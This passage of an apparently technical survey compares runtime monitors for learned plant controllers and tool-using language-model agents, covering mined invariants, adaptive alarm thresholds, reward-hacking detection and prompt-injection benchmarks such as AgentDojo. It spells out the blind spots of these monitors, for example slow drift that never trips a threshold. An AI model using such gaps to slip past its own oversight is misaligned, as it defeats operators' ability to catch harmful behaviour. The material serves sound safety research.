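With L = 0.01 and a threshold of 5 millimetres, the level can rise by 0.05 millimetres a minute, or 72 millimetres a day, without triggering an alarm. The water would reach the rim, at 1,000 millimetres, after a little over four days. If the level rose twice as fast, the alarm would sound after 69 minutes, when the water had risen by only 7 millimetres.

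A smaller L narrows this blind spot but prolongs the alarms that harmless changes set off. With L = 0.001, drift goes unnoticed only up to 7.2 millimetres a day. But if an approved update moves the level by 50 millimetres, the alarm continues for 38 hours, compared with just under four hours when L is 0.01. Adding up the gaps over time, as GeCo does with residuals, would reduce the blind spot but not remove it, because the smallest gaps would still not count.

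The problem is worst for a policy that changes continuously. If the policy changes only once a night, the reference has caught up by the next update, and the level can move at most 5 millimetres a night without an alarm.

A moving window has a similar weakness. The average of the last hour lags a steady drift by about half an hour, so with the same threshold the monitor would miss a rise of up to 240 millimetres a day. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a moving window to detect abnormal observations while a policy is still training.

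Some evidence on continuous adaptation comes from computer security. *METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that monitors a computer's processes, files and network connections and keeps learning from its logs. The continued learning is meant to avoid the false alarms that detectors with a fixed model of normal activity raise when users install software or change how they work. When the researchers tested incremental learning without safeguards, it flagged every 15-minute window that contained an attack, but also an average of 340 harmless windows per dataset, about half of the average total of 691. The average precision was 0.018.

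Ying and colleagues attribute this partly to catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. A monitor for the water tank might forget the summer pattern during the winter and flag it again the next summer. The usual remedy is to replay old examples during training, but replaying an attack could teach the detector that attacks are normal, and filtering out the attacks first would require already being able to detect them.

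They got around this with a rule that doesn't depend on the learned model. It treats every network connection as suspicious, passes the suspicion on to any process or file that receives its data, and keeps suspicious items out of the replay memory. With this and two other safeguards, the average number of false positives fell to 6.7 and precision rose to 0.43, while the detector still found 95 per cent of the attack windows. It continued to raise false alarms just after a change of environment.

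This rule works because the attacks come from outside the computer. A learned controller makes its own bad decisions, so a plant monitor has no equally simple way to keep them out of its training data.

### Keeping what held under several policies

Engineers could also keep only the relations that have survived every policy so far. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, gave this idea a statistical form. They look for the causes of a target variable Y in data from several environments, such as cells in which experimenters have switched off different genes. They assume that for some set S* of predictors, the same equation holds in every environment:

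Y = μ + γ · X(S*) + ε

The constant μ, the coefficients γ and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the predictors in S*. The distribution of the predictors may differ considerably between environments. For a learned controller, each version of the policy would be a separate environment.

The method has three steps:

1. For every subset of the candidate predictors, test whether the equation for Y is the same in all environments. A fast version fits one regression to all the data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment.
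2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Keep only the predictors that appear in every remaining subset.

If each test wrongly rejects a true set at most 5 per cent of the time, the probability that the result contains only members of S* is at least 95 per cent. This is because the result is the intersection of the surviving subsets, so it can't contain anything outside S* if S* is one of them.

Suppose the target is the change in the SWaT tank's level over one second. The log covers two policies. They start pump P101 at different levels of the next tank, which LIT301 measures. The table shows what the tests should find for four of the subsets.

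| Predictors | Same equation under both policies? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow | No | The timing of the missing outflow depends on the policy |
| Inflow and LIT301 | No | LIT301 stands in for the pump, but each policy starts the pump at a different level |
| Inflow and outflow | Yes | The tank has not changed |
| Inflow, outflow and LIT301 | Yes | LIT301 gets a coefficient of zero |

The surviving subsets share only inflow and outflow, and the method correctly names these as the causes. With a log from only one policy, even the empty subset would pass, so the method would name no causes. This agrees with the earlier result that adding data from a second controller can make it possible to separate a plant from its controller.

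The method is simpler for if-then rules. A rule has a confidence of 1 in a combined log only if it has a confidence of 1 under each policy. Engineers could therefore mine all the logs together, as long as they checked that each policy supplied enough cases.

The guarantee doesn't fully apply to a plant. Peters and colleagues exclude feedback loops that pass through the target and don't establish how far the method extends to other feedback. A controller creates such a loop through the target, because an error in the level reading can move the valve, which changes the inflow. Testing every subset also takes a lot of computation. GeCo's limit of three signals would reduce the number to 18,473 subsets per target, but the guarantee fails if the true set has four members.

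The greater drawback is that the method loses the relations that describe decisions. If the target is the command to MV101, a policy update changes the target's own equation, which the method doesn't allow. When the policies differ enough, no subset of predictors passes. The remaining relations are mostly physical, so the monitor would not raise an alarm while a new policy let the tank overflow.

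A few control-logic relations would survive if every policy so far had satisfied them. For example, if ten policies in a row had closed MV101 before the level reached 900 millimetres, an eleventh that didn't would be worth investigating. But even if those ten policies were independent, up to 26 per cent of policies trained in the same way might not close MV101 before that level. Successive versions of one network are not independent, so the evidence is weaker still.

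### When a good and a bad policy look the same

If an improved policy and a degraded one produce signals with exactly the same probabilities, any monitor that reads only those signals will raise alarms equally often under both. Its detection rate for the degraded policy will therefore equal its false-alarm rate for the improved one, and a longer log or a better algorithm won't change that.

The argument also covers policies that look nearly the same in the signals. The total variation distance between two policies is the most that the probability of any event in the signals can differ between them. A monitor's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.1 and the monitor flags 1 per cent of the improved policy's logs, it can flag at most 11 per cent of the degraded policy's.

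Suppose a policy refills the tank at 400 millimetres. This saves valve movements and does no harm if the tank floor is clean, but it may send dirty water to customers if the floor has a layer of sediment. Unless a meter measures cloudiness, the log is the same in both cases. The right verdict can also depend on something no sensor could measure, such as whether the town has a legal duty to keep 450 millimetres in reserve for fighting fires. If it does, the policy breaches that duty; otherwise, the policy is an improvement.

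Skurka and colleagues make a similar point about their own monitors. They define the ideal monitor as the one whose risk estimates from the observations alone have the smallest mean squared error. Even this monitor can misjudge the risk, because the observations don't fully reveal the system's state.

Somebody therefore has to supply a standard from outside the log. A safety limit, such as an alarm at 900 millimetres, works immediately but covers only dangers that an engineer has thought of. In a reward audit, staff measure what the owner wants, such as water quality at customers' taps, and check whether it has improved along with the reward used in training. This can reveal a badly chosen reward, though perhaps only after weeks. A human reviewer can consider things that nobody wrote down, but can't examine every refill.

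In practice, bad policies often produce different signals. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) studied reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the stated reward but does badly at the intended task. As models became more capable, reward hacking often came with an abrupt change in behaviour. This led to a benchmark in which a detector is given one trusted policy and must identify which other policies are problematic without seeing the true reward. The policies control simulated traffic or choose responses to COVID. The benchmark leaves out policies that were hard to classify, so it is probably easier than detecting bad policies in practice.

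*Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested a cruder change. A policy took one action 10 per cent of the time for 10,000 steps, and then a simulated malfunction made it take that action 90 per cent of the time. The detector's estimated probability of an anomaly then became high.

These results suggest that identical signals are an extreme case and that a monitor can often detect a change for the worse. But it would also detect an equally abrupt improvement. In the benchmark, a researcher used the policies' true reward, an outside standard, to decide which ones were problematic.

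### Keeping the alarm rate constant

Several statistical methods promise to control errors even while conditions keep changing. They differ in which errors they control and what they assume.

The conformal thresholds that failed on later SWaT logs assume that new normal data resemble the calibration data. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed this assumption. At each step, their method predicts a range for the next value, and err(t) is 1 if the true value falls outside the range and 0 if it doesn't. The method then adjusts its working error level α(t):

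α(t+1) = α(t) + γ · (α − err(t))

Here α is the target error rate and γ is a step size. After a miss, α(t) falls, which widens the next range. Over T steps, the fraction of misses differs from α by at most (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ), for any sequence of data. In tests on share prices, a version with a fixed error level missed far too often for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to its target.

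The method needs the true value after every prediction, which a level meter can supply one second later. But Gibbs and Candès designed it for prediction, and its guarantee on the long-run miss rate becomes a weakness if each miss counts as an alarm. The guarantee holds for any data, including data from a plant run by a dangerous policy, so the long-run alarm rate is the same whether the policy is good or bad.

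For the tank, with their step size of 0.005 and a target of 0.001, a single alarm takes α(t) from 0.001 to about −0.004. A negative value makes the range infinitely wide, so no reading can fall outside it. Since α(t) recovers by only 0.000005 a second, the monitor can't raise another alarm for about 13 minutes. The overflow in the earlier example took less than seven minutes. Operators could watch the width of the range instead, because it would still show that the predictions had become worse.

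### Testing whether results have got worse

Once somebody has defined a bad result, the monitor has to test whether a run of bad results after an update is more than bad luck. Ordinary statistical tests don't account for repeated checking. If an engineer ran an independent test every night with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days would be 79 per cent.

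*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a test that can run after every new result. The user chooses a loss, which for the tank could be 1 if a refill breaks a limit and 0 if it doesn't. The risk is the average loss. The test calculates an upper bound on the risk before deployment and a lower bound on the average risk since then. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance. If the average risk never rises by more than the tolerance, the probability of a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however long the test runs.

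Changes that do no harm therefore cause few alarms, even if they break every mined rule. But someone must supply the loss for at least some of the results, though it can arrive late. The test also assumes that the loss has an upper limit, that the results are independent and that the model stays fixed. Successive refills under feedback are not independent, so the guarantee would hold only approximately in a plant.

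Averaging over the whole period can also hide a recent decline. Suppose the risk is 2 per cent for 1,000 refills and then jumps to 20 per cent after an update. The average takes another 200 refills, or 50 days, to reach 5 per cent. Starting a new average after every update would avoid this. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a more general solution, which starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of those tests does. The guarantee then concerns the average time between false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a method of this kind, the expected delay in detecting a rise in risk is longer when the rise is smaller.

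*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for image classifiers that keep adapting to new, unlabelled images. The test compares the average risk of the whole sequence of models with the risk of the original model. It has no labels during deployment, so it estimates how often the model is wrong from the model's uncertainty. It also recalculates the uncertainty cut-off after each update, because some adaptation methods make a model more confident over time. The earlier test in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) also works without labels, but for a model that doesn't change.

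In one experiment, Schirmer and colleagues made a classifier adapt much too fast, until it put every image in the same class. The monitor detected the rise in risk shortly afterwards. For methods that adapt only the network's last layer, uncertainty was a poor guide, and the monitor missed severe shifts until they replaced uncertainty with another measure. They note that detection may take too long where a delay would be harmful. They did not test controllers, and a policy can be confident about a bad decision, so uncertainty may be a less reliable substitute for an outside standard in a plant.

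### Betting against a change

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) aims to ignore mild changes in a model's inputs and to raise an alarm when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. It ranks each new data point against earlier ones by how badly the model predicted it. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. An imaginary gambler bets that some ranks will come up more often than others. If nothing has changed, the gambler has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 100, so an alarm set at that point would rarely go off.

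Without adjustment, the gambler would also profit from harmless covariate shift. The method therefore reweights earlier data to match the current inputs. It still raises an alarm if the inputs move too far from the earlier data for any weighting to compensate. The guarantee depends on the weights being correct.

In a plant, the result would depend on what the model predicts. If it predicts the next tank level from the present level and flows, a policy update changes only how often different inputs occur, and the monitor should adapt. A leak would change the relation between those inputs and the next level, and should raise an alarm. If the model predicts the valve command, every real policy update changes the relation between the inputs and the command, so the monitor would flag both good and bad updates. Prinster and colleagues did not test either case.

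*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies betting to a learned controller with a stated safety limit. A barrier certificate is a function B that gives each state a non-negative number. B must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average it must not rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of B at the start. For the tank, a value of 0.02 at a starting level of 600 millimetres would mean the risk of an overflow is at most 2 per cent.

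When a neural network learns B from data, the certificate may be wrong, or may become wrong when conditions change. The monitor therefore tests the third condition while the system runs. It keeps a measure of evidence M, which starts at 1:

M(t+1) = M(t) · (1 + λ · [B(t+1) − B(t)])

The monitor sets the bet λ, which is zero or more, before the next reading arrives. If the certificate is valid, the expected value of M doesn't increase, and the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20.

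The choice of bet affects how large M can grow. Suppose B falls from 0.1 to 0.02 and then rises to 0.4. A monitor that always places the largest permitted bet ends with M = 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 and raises no alarm. One that stops betting while B is falling can reach M = 0.4 / 0.02 = 20. Cao and colleagues set the bet based on recent changes in B to get this benefit.

They tested the monitor on a pre-trained policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements of a robot arm. They counted a state as unsafe if the arm left a defined workspace. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the commanded movements by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force, and ran the policy 180 times with a fault present. In one setting, an alarm locked the arm's brakes. In another, they used the collected data to correct the policy's actions.

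| Result with a fault present | Policy alone | Stopped at alarm | Corrected policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised an alarm | 76.1% | 76.1% | 18.3% |
| Left the workspace | 46.1% | 10.6% | 0.6% |
| Completed the task | 6.7% | 5.6% | 56.1% |

The monitor raised no alarms in the fault-free runs, but there were probably only 30 of these, too few to rule out a false alarm rate of almost 10 per cent. The formal guarantee was also weaker than usual, because Cao and colleagues lowered the alarm level at the start of each run to get earlier alarms. This raised the limit on false alarms from 10 to 27 per cent. In some runs the arm still left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to raise an alarm.

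Unlike most results on mined invariants, these come from a learned controller. But the faults only changed what happened to the policy's commands, so the tests did not cover a policy that had itself become worse. The monitor could catch such a policy in principle, because B includes a safety limit and rises as the system approaches it. However, the system can move towards danger without triggering an alarm if B behaves as the certificate allows.

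The guarantee covers one episode, such as one attempt at a task. The policy and the certificate stay fixed during an episode and can change only between episodes, when M returns to 1. A water plant has no natural episodes, but its owner could treat the time between two updates as an episode. The owner could limit the risk of any false alarm in a year of nightly updates to 5 per cent by giving each night an equal share of that risk. The alarm level would then rise from 20 to 7,300, and the monitor would take longer to detect a bad update. Engineers might also have to train a new certificate for each policy, since B describes the plant and the policy together.

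## Can invariants be mined for software agents that act through tools?

A language-model agent that handles airline bookings leaves a log much like a plant's. It acts by calling tools, which are functions its developers let it use, such as one that looks up a reservation and another that cancels it. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records four things about each call: the tool's name, the arguments the agent supplied, the result and the call's position in the run. The list of calls from one run is called a trace. Names and arguments correspond to a plant's actuator commands, and results to its sensor readings.

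A row of a plant log describes the whole plant at one moment, so a miner can find rules within single rows. A single tool call shows much less, and rules for agents are mostly about the order of calls. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names three common forms.

| Form | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence | A must come before B | The agent looks up a reservation before cancelling it |
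| Response | B must come after A | The agent closes every file it opens |
| Absence | A must never occur | The agent never deletes a customer's account |

A monitor can check precedence and absence rules before it lets a call through. AgentLTL and VIGIL check response rules, such as a rule that the agent must close any file it opens, at the end of the run, because the agent might still comply until then.

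### Mining a rule from five traces

The following traces are invented. R1 to R7 are reservation numbers.

| Trace | Calls in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | look up R1, cancel R1, refund R1 |
| 2 | look up R2, search flights, cancel R2, refund R2 |
| 3 | search flights, book R3 |
| 4 | look up R4, look up R5, cancel R5, refund R5 |
| 5 | look up R6, cancel R6, refund R6, book R7 |

Suppose a miner tests the rule "the agent looks up a reservation before cancelling it". The traces contain four cancellations, and a lookup of the same reservation comes before each one. The confidence is 4/4 = 1, so the miner keeps the rule. The miner rejects "the agent searches for flights before booking", because trace 5 has a booking without a search and the confidence is 1/2.

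The rule has to include the reservation number. Otherwise it would require only that some lookup come before a cancellation, and an agent that had looked up only R4 could cancel R5.

Suppose a customer books a flight, notices that the date is wrong and asks the agent to undo it. The sixth trace is: search flights, book R8, cancel R8, refund R8. The booking tool has already returned all the details of R8, so the agent has no reason to look it up. The trace still breaks the mined rule, so the monitor raises a false alarm. As with the four refills of the tank, four cases without a violation can't rule out a failure rate of up to 53 per cent.

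A better rule would require the reservation's details to appear in a call's result before the agent cancels the reservation. This rule holds in all six traces. But a miner can find it only if someone has chosen in advance to include relations between one call's arguments and another call's results among the candidates.

Even for ordinary programs, many mined invariants hold in the recorded runs but not in general. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (2026) reports a manual check of samples from two tools. This problem affected 76 per cent of the sampled invariants from Daikon and 18 per cent of those from Oca, a newer tool in which a language model reads the program's source code and proposes candidates. An agent's decisions come from a neural network, so Oca would have no equivalent source code to read.

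### Rules that people write down

Most monitors for agents use written rules, which correspond to invariants derived from a plant's design. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts the rules from policy documents, and people then check and complete them. One rule for an airline requires the agent to confirm, before cancelling a reservation, that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. Another requires the refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of that reservation.

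VIGIL compiles its rules from the documents supplied with "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools for agents. In AgentLTL, people write the rules directly in a formal language. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) extracts them from prompts and tool descriptions, and *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) adds rules that depend on a tool's current state.

Soteria's agents broke no rules in 207 tasks with any of four models, whereas the best alternative complied in at most 93 per cent of tasks. Soteria's perfect score is unsurprising, because its monitor blocks any call that would break the rules used for scoring. Task success is more informative, and it was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can return to a plan that Soteria has checked in advance. In a test on 152 labelled runs, VIGIL caught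 95.8 per cent of the violations, and 89.6 per cent of its alarms were correct.

As in a plant, results depend on the response to an alarm. When Elkoussy and Perez blocked a call with a warning but allowed it if the agent repeated it, compliance improved for five of seven models. Ending the run after repeated violations was the worst setting for four models, because the agent had no chance to recover.

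### Rules mined from normal runs

The work closest to rule mining in plants is Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, which learns from the logged tool calls of agents working normally. One of the test agents directs patients to clinic departments. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, asks which departments to recommend and then gets a checklist from each of them. TraceAegis mines rules in three steps:

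1. It gives each tool a level, based on how early the tool appears in the traces. Tools that appear in either order, such as the orthopaedics and psychiatry checklists, share a level.
2. It splits each trace into paths with one tool per level, so a patient who needs two departments produces two paths.
3. A language model describes the conditions for each path, such as knee pain for orthopaedics, and merges the descriptions of paths that use the same tools.

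The monitor flags a run if it contains a path that never appeared in the log, or if a language model judges that the conditions don't match.

Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for the clinic agent and the same numbers for a purchasing agent. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis caught 289 of the abnormal clinic runs and 280 of the abnormal purchasing runs. Without the mined rules, DeepSeek-V3 caught 233 and 227. The published precision and accuracy correspond to about 10 false alarms in 300 normal clinic runs (3 per cent) and 21 in 300 normal purchasing runs (7 per cent). With the smaller model Gemma-3-27B, false alarms in the clinic rose to about 108 in 300, so the monitor's quality depends heavily on the model that writes and checks the rules.

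These results come from agents with a learned policy, unlike nearly all results for mined invariants in plants. But both agents follow a fixed workflow, and a normal clinic run averages fewer than five calls, so a new order of calls is a good sign of trouble in these agents. TraceAegis would probably also flag the airline agent's harmless sixth trace. Liu and colleagues report no test in which the workflow changed or the model was replaced.

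### Learning from failures as well

Other methods also need examples of failure. *AgentGuard* (2026) derives rules from failed coding-agent runs that people have reviewed. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on traces labeled as successes or failures, then derives a small state diagram that a person can inspect.

With a threshold meant to flag 10 per cent of successful runs, PrefixGuard caught 56 to 93 per cent of failed runs on average, depending on the benchmark. DeepLog and LogBERT, two detectors that look for unusual sequences in logs, caught 8 to 56 per cent, usually just before the run ended. Huang and colleagues did not measure how well PrefixGuard works on new tasks or new agents.

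They also found a problem with mining rules from successful runs. They wrote five rules based on a shop's policies and checked 265 runs that the benchmark had scored as successful. At least one rule failed in 21 of them, and the rule that an order's status must permit the requested change failed in 12. A miner that requires a confidence of exactly 1 would therefore discard a good rule. Allowing exceptions would keep it but also admit more coincidental rules.

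### Learning probabilities instead of rules

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, combine a written definition of danger with probabilities learned from traces. Experts choose a few true-or-false conditions and mark some combinations as unsafe. For a simulated household agent, the conditions might be "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away too long". Each combination is a state, and the method counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs:

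probability of moving from state i to state j = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the total from i, and kᵢ is the number of next states that the experts consider possible. Adding 1 prevents the monitor from treating a possible move as impossible just because the log doesn't contain it. The monitor then calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

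With few traces, the added 1 makes the monitor very cautious. Suppose a state has four recorded moves and three possible next states, one of them unsafe. Even if none of those moves led to the unsafe state, the estimated probability of entering it is 1/7, or 14 per cent. A monitor that requires a 0.9 probability of staying safe would intervene.

Wang and colleagues used 30 traces per task to monitor an agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

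| Response to an alarm | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning to the agent's prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the stricter threshold prevented most unsafe runs, but it also cut the number of completed tasks by more than four fifths. The threshold mattered just as much for a simulated self-driving system that did not use a language model. On safe drives, the false positive rate was zero at a threshold of 0.3, 75 per cent at 0.5 and 100 per cent at 0.7.

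Because experts define what is unsafe, ProbGuard can catch dangerous behavior that a rule miner would treat as normal. But its probabilities describe the model that produced the traces, and the monitor doesn't update them while it runs, so engineers would need new traces after changing the model. Wang and colleagues calculate that a formal guarantee for the household tasks would require between 530 and about 100,000 traces, far more than the 30 they used.

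### What the logs leave out

A monitor can use only what the trace records. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters by replaying recorded traces through MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against temporal rules. They ran no agents. One set of traces came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use email, banking and travel tools and some of the data contains planted instructions. The other came from STAC, a set of 483 attacks built from calls that look harmless individually.

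They wrote five generic rules by hand. Each requires an approval before a certain type of risky action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- operating a device or changing its settings

Keywords in a tool's name determined its type.

The rules flagged 71.8 per cent of the STAC attacks and 70.1 per cent of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 36 of 123 benign AgentDojo runs, or 29.3 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 22 to 38 per cent), a figure that Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) repeat in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. At that rate, an agent that handled 200 harmless tasks a day would trigger about 59 false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking calls.

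They attribute this to the data rather than the logic. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and never replies to the agent, so the traces can't contain an approval, and a rule that requires approval before a payment flags every payment. In the banking tasks, where payments are part of the job, the rules flagged 79 per cent of harmless runs. Only six of the STAC traces contain a call that looks like an approval, and neither benchmark records times.

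τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, offers a comparison because its agent must ask before changing anything. A search of 1,980 τ-bench traces found that the user gave permission before the change in 52.5 per cent. A miner could find an approval rule in such a log, but not in AgentDojo's.

A more specific rule did better with the data AgentDojo does record. It flags a payment only if the recipient's account number hasn't appeared in earlier account data. This reduced alarms on harmless banking runs from 11 to 6 out of 25, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79 to 70 per cent. The monitor should accept an account number as known only if it came from a lookup the agent made, because anyone can write one in an email. For future benchmarks, Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields per event, including the time, an identifier for any approval, and the state before and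 after.

### Agents compared with plants

| Feature | Plant | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation laws | Water and energy balances hold under any controller | None, although software may enforce similar bookkeeping |
| Tasks | One process, repeated all day | Whatever users ask for |
| Repetition | Many cycles under one controller | Often only a few runs of each task |
| Change of policy | Rare with a programmed controller | Possible with every new model version or prompt |
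| Log | Noisy readings and some unmeasured quantities | Exact text of every call and result |
| Interfaces | Sensors drift and need recalibration | Tool names and arguments stay fixed until a developer changes them |

Exact logs remove some of the hardest steps in mining. They show whether a lookup came before a cancellation, so the miner doesn't need to fit bell curves, choose cut points or keep running totals of residuals. Mining is harder when a rule covers a type of action, because the tools must then be labelled by type. The keyword method of Kekatos and colleagues matched hand-made labels exactly for only 47 of 54 tools. Even a complete list of tool calls can miss some of what the agent did. Li and colleagues point out that VIGIL can't monitor calculations inside a script that the agent runs.

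The lack of repetition is harder to overcome. The shop traces that Huang and colleagues checked cover 114 tasks in 359 runs by four agents, or about three runs per task. But agents are easier to repeat than plants because engineers can rerun them on a copy of the database. They could give a new model the old tasks and compare the mined rules the same day, whereas the water tank needed 75 days to produce 300 refills. Separate runs are also closer to independent cases than neighbouring seconds in a plant log. The comparison would still cover only the tasks the engineers had collected.

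Some evidence suggests that the choice of model affects how often monitors flag harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues applied the same five rules to AgentDojo traces from 22 models, and the rules flagged 16.7 to 34.8 per cent of harmless runs, depending on the model. The tools and the benchmark were the same, so the models must have used the tools differently, although chance probably explains part of the spread because each model had only about 120 harmless runs.

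### Which rules would survive a new model?

The relations most like physical ones are those the tools or the database enforce. A database can't return a record that was never written, so if a lookup returns reservation R9, someone must have created it earlier. An account balance should change by payments in minus payments out. If an agent uses a correct confirmation code that is long and random, the code must have come from an earlier message or tool result, because the agent couldn't have guessed it.

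These relations hold for any model, but a monitor can check the first two only if the log records changes from every program and person that can change the data. The tank equation has the same weakness if water can leave through a pipe without a meter. A copy of the database that lags behind the original can also cause a false alarm. Like the tank equation, these relations don't show whether a decision was right, so an agent that cancels the wrong customer's reservation can satisfy all of them.

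One of AgentLTL's rules requires every file path, identifier and number in an agent's answer to appear in some tool result. A model can break this rule by answering from memory, sometimes correctly, so the rule describes how the agent should behave rather than what is possible.

The rule mined from the five airline traces may describe only a habit. If the cancellation tool accepts any valid reservation number, the agent could take the number from the customer's message and skip the lookup. Other habits include searching for flights before a cancellation and always getting the orthopaedics checklist before the psychiatry one. A new model could drop any of these without doing harm.

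Developers can make a useful habit hold for any model by building it into the tool. For example, the cancellation tool could require a code that only the lookup tool returns. Every model would then have to call the lookup tool before cancelling, even in cases like the sixth trace, unless the booking tool also returned the code.

What the tool checks affects both how many harmless actions it blocks and which hazards it misses. Zheng and colleagues studied cases in which another program changes a database record after an agent has read it but before the agent acts. One safeguard blocked the agent's action if the record's version number had changed. In 1,600 tests with harmless changes, it blocked 80 per cent of the actions. Another safeguard rechecked only the conditions that made the action safe, such as whether a data snapshot had passed validation. It blocked none of the 1,600 and allowed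 no unsafe actions in the cases its conditions covered, but it failed to stop any of the five hazards tested that they did not cover.
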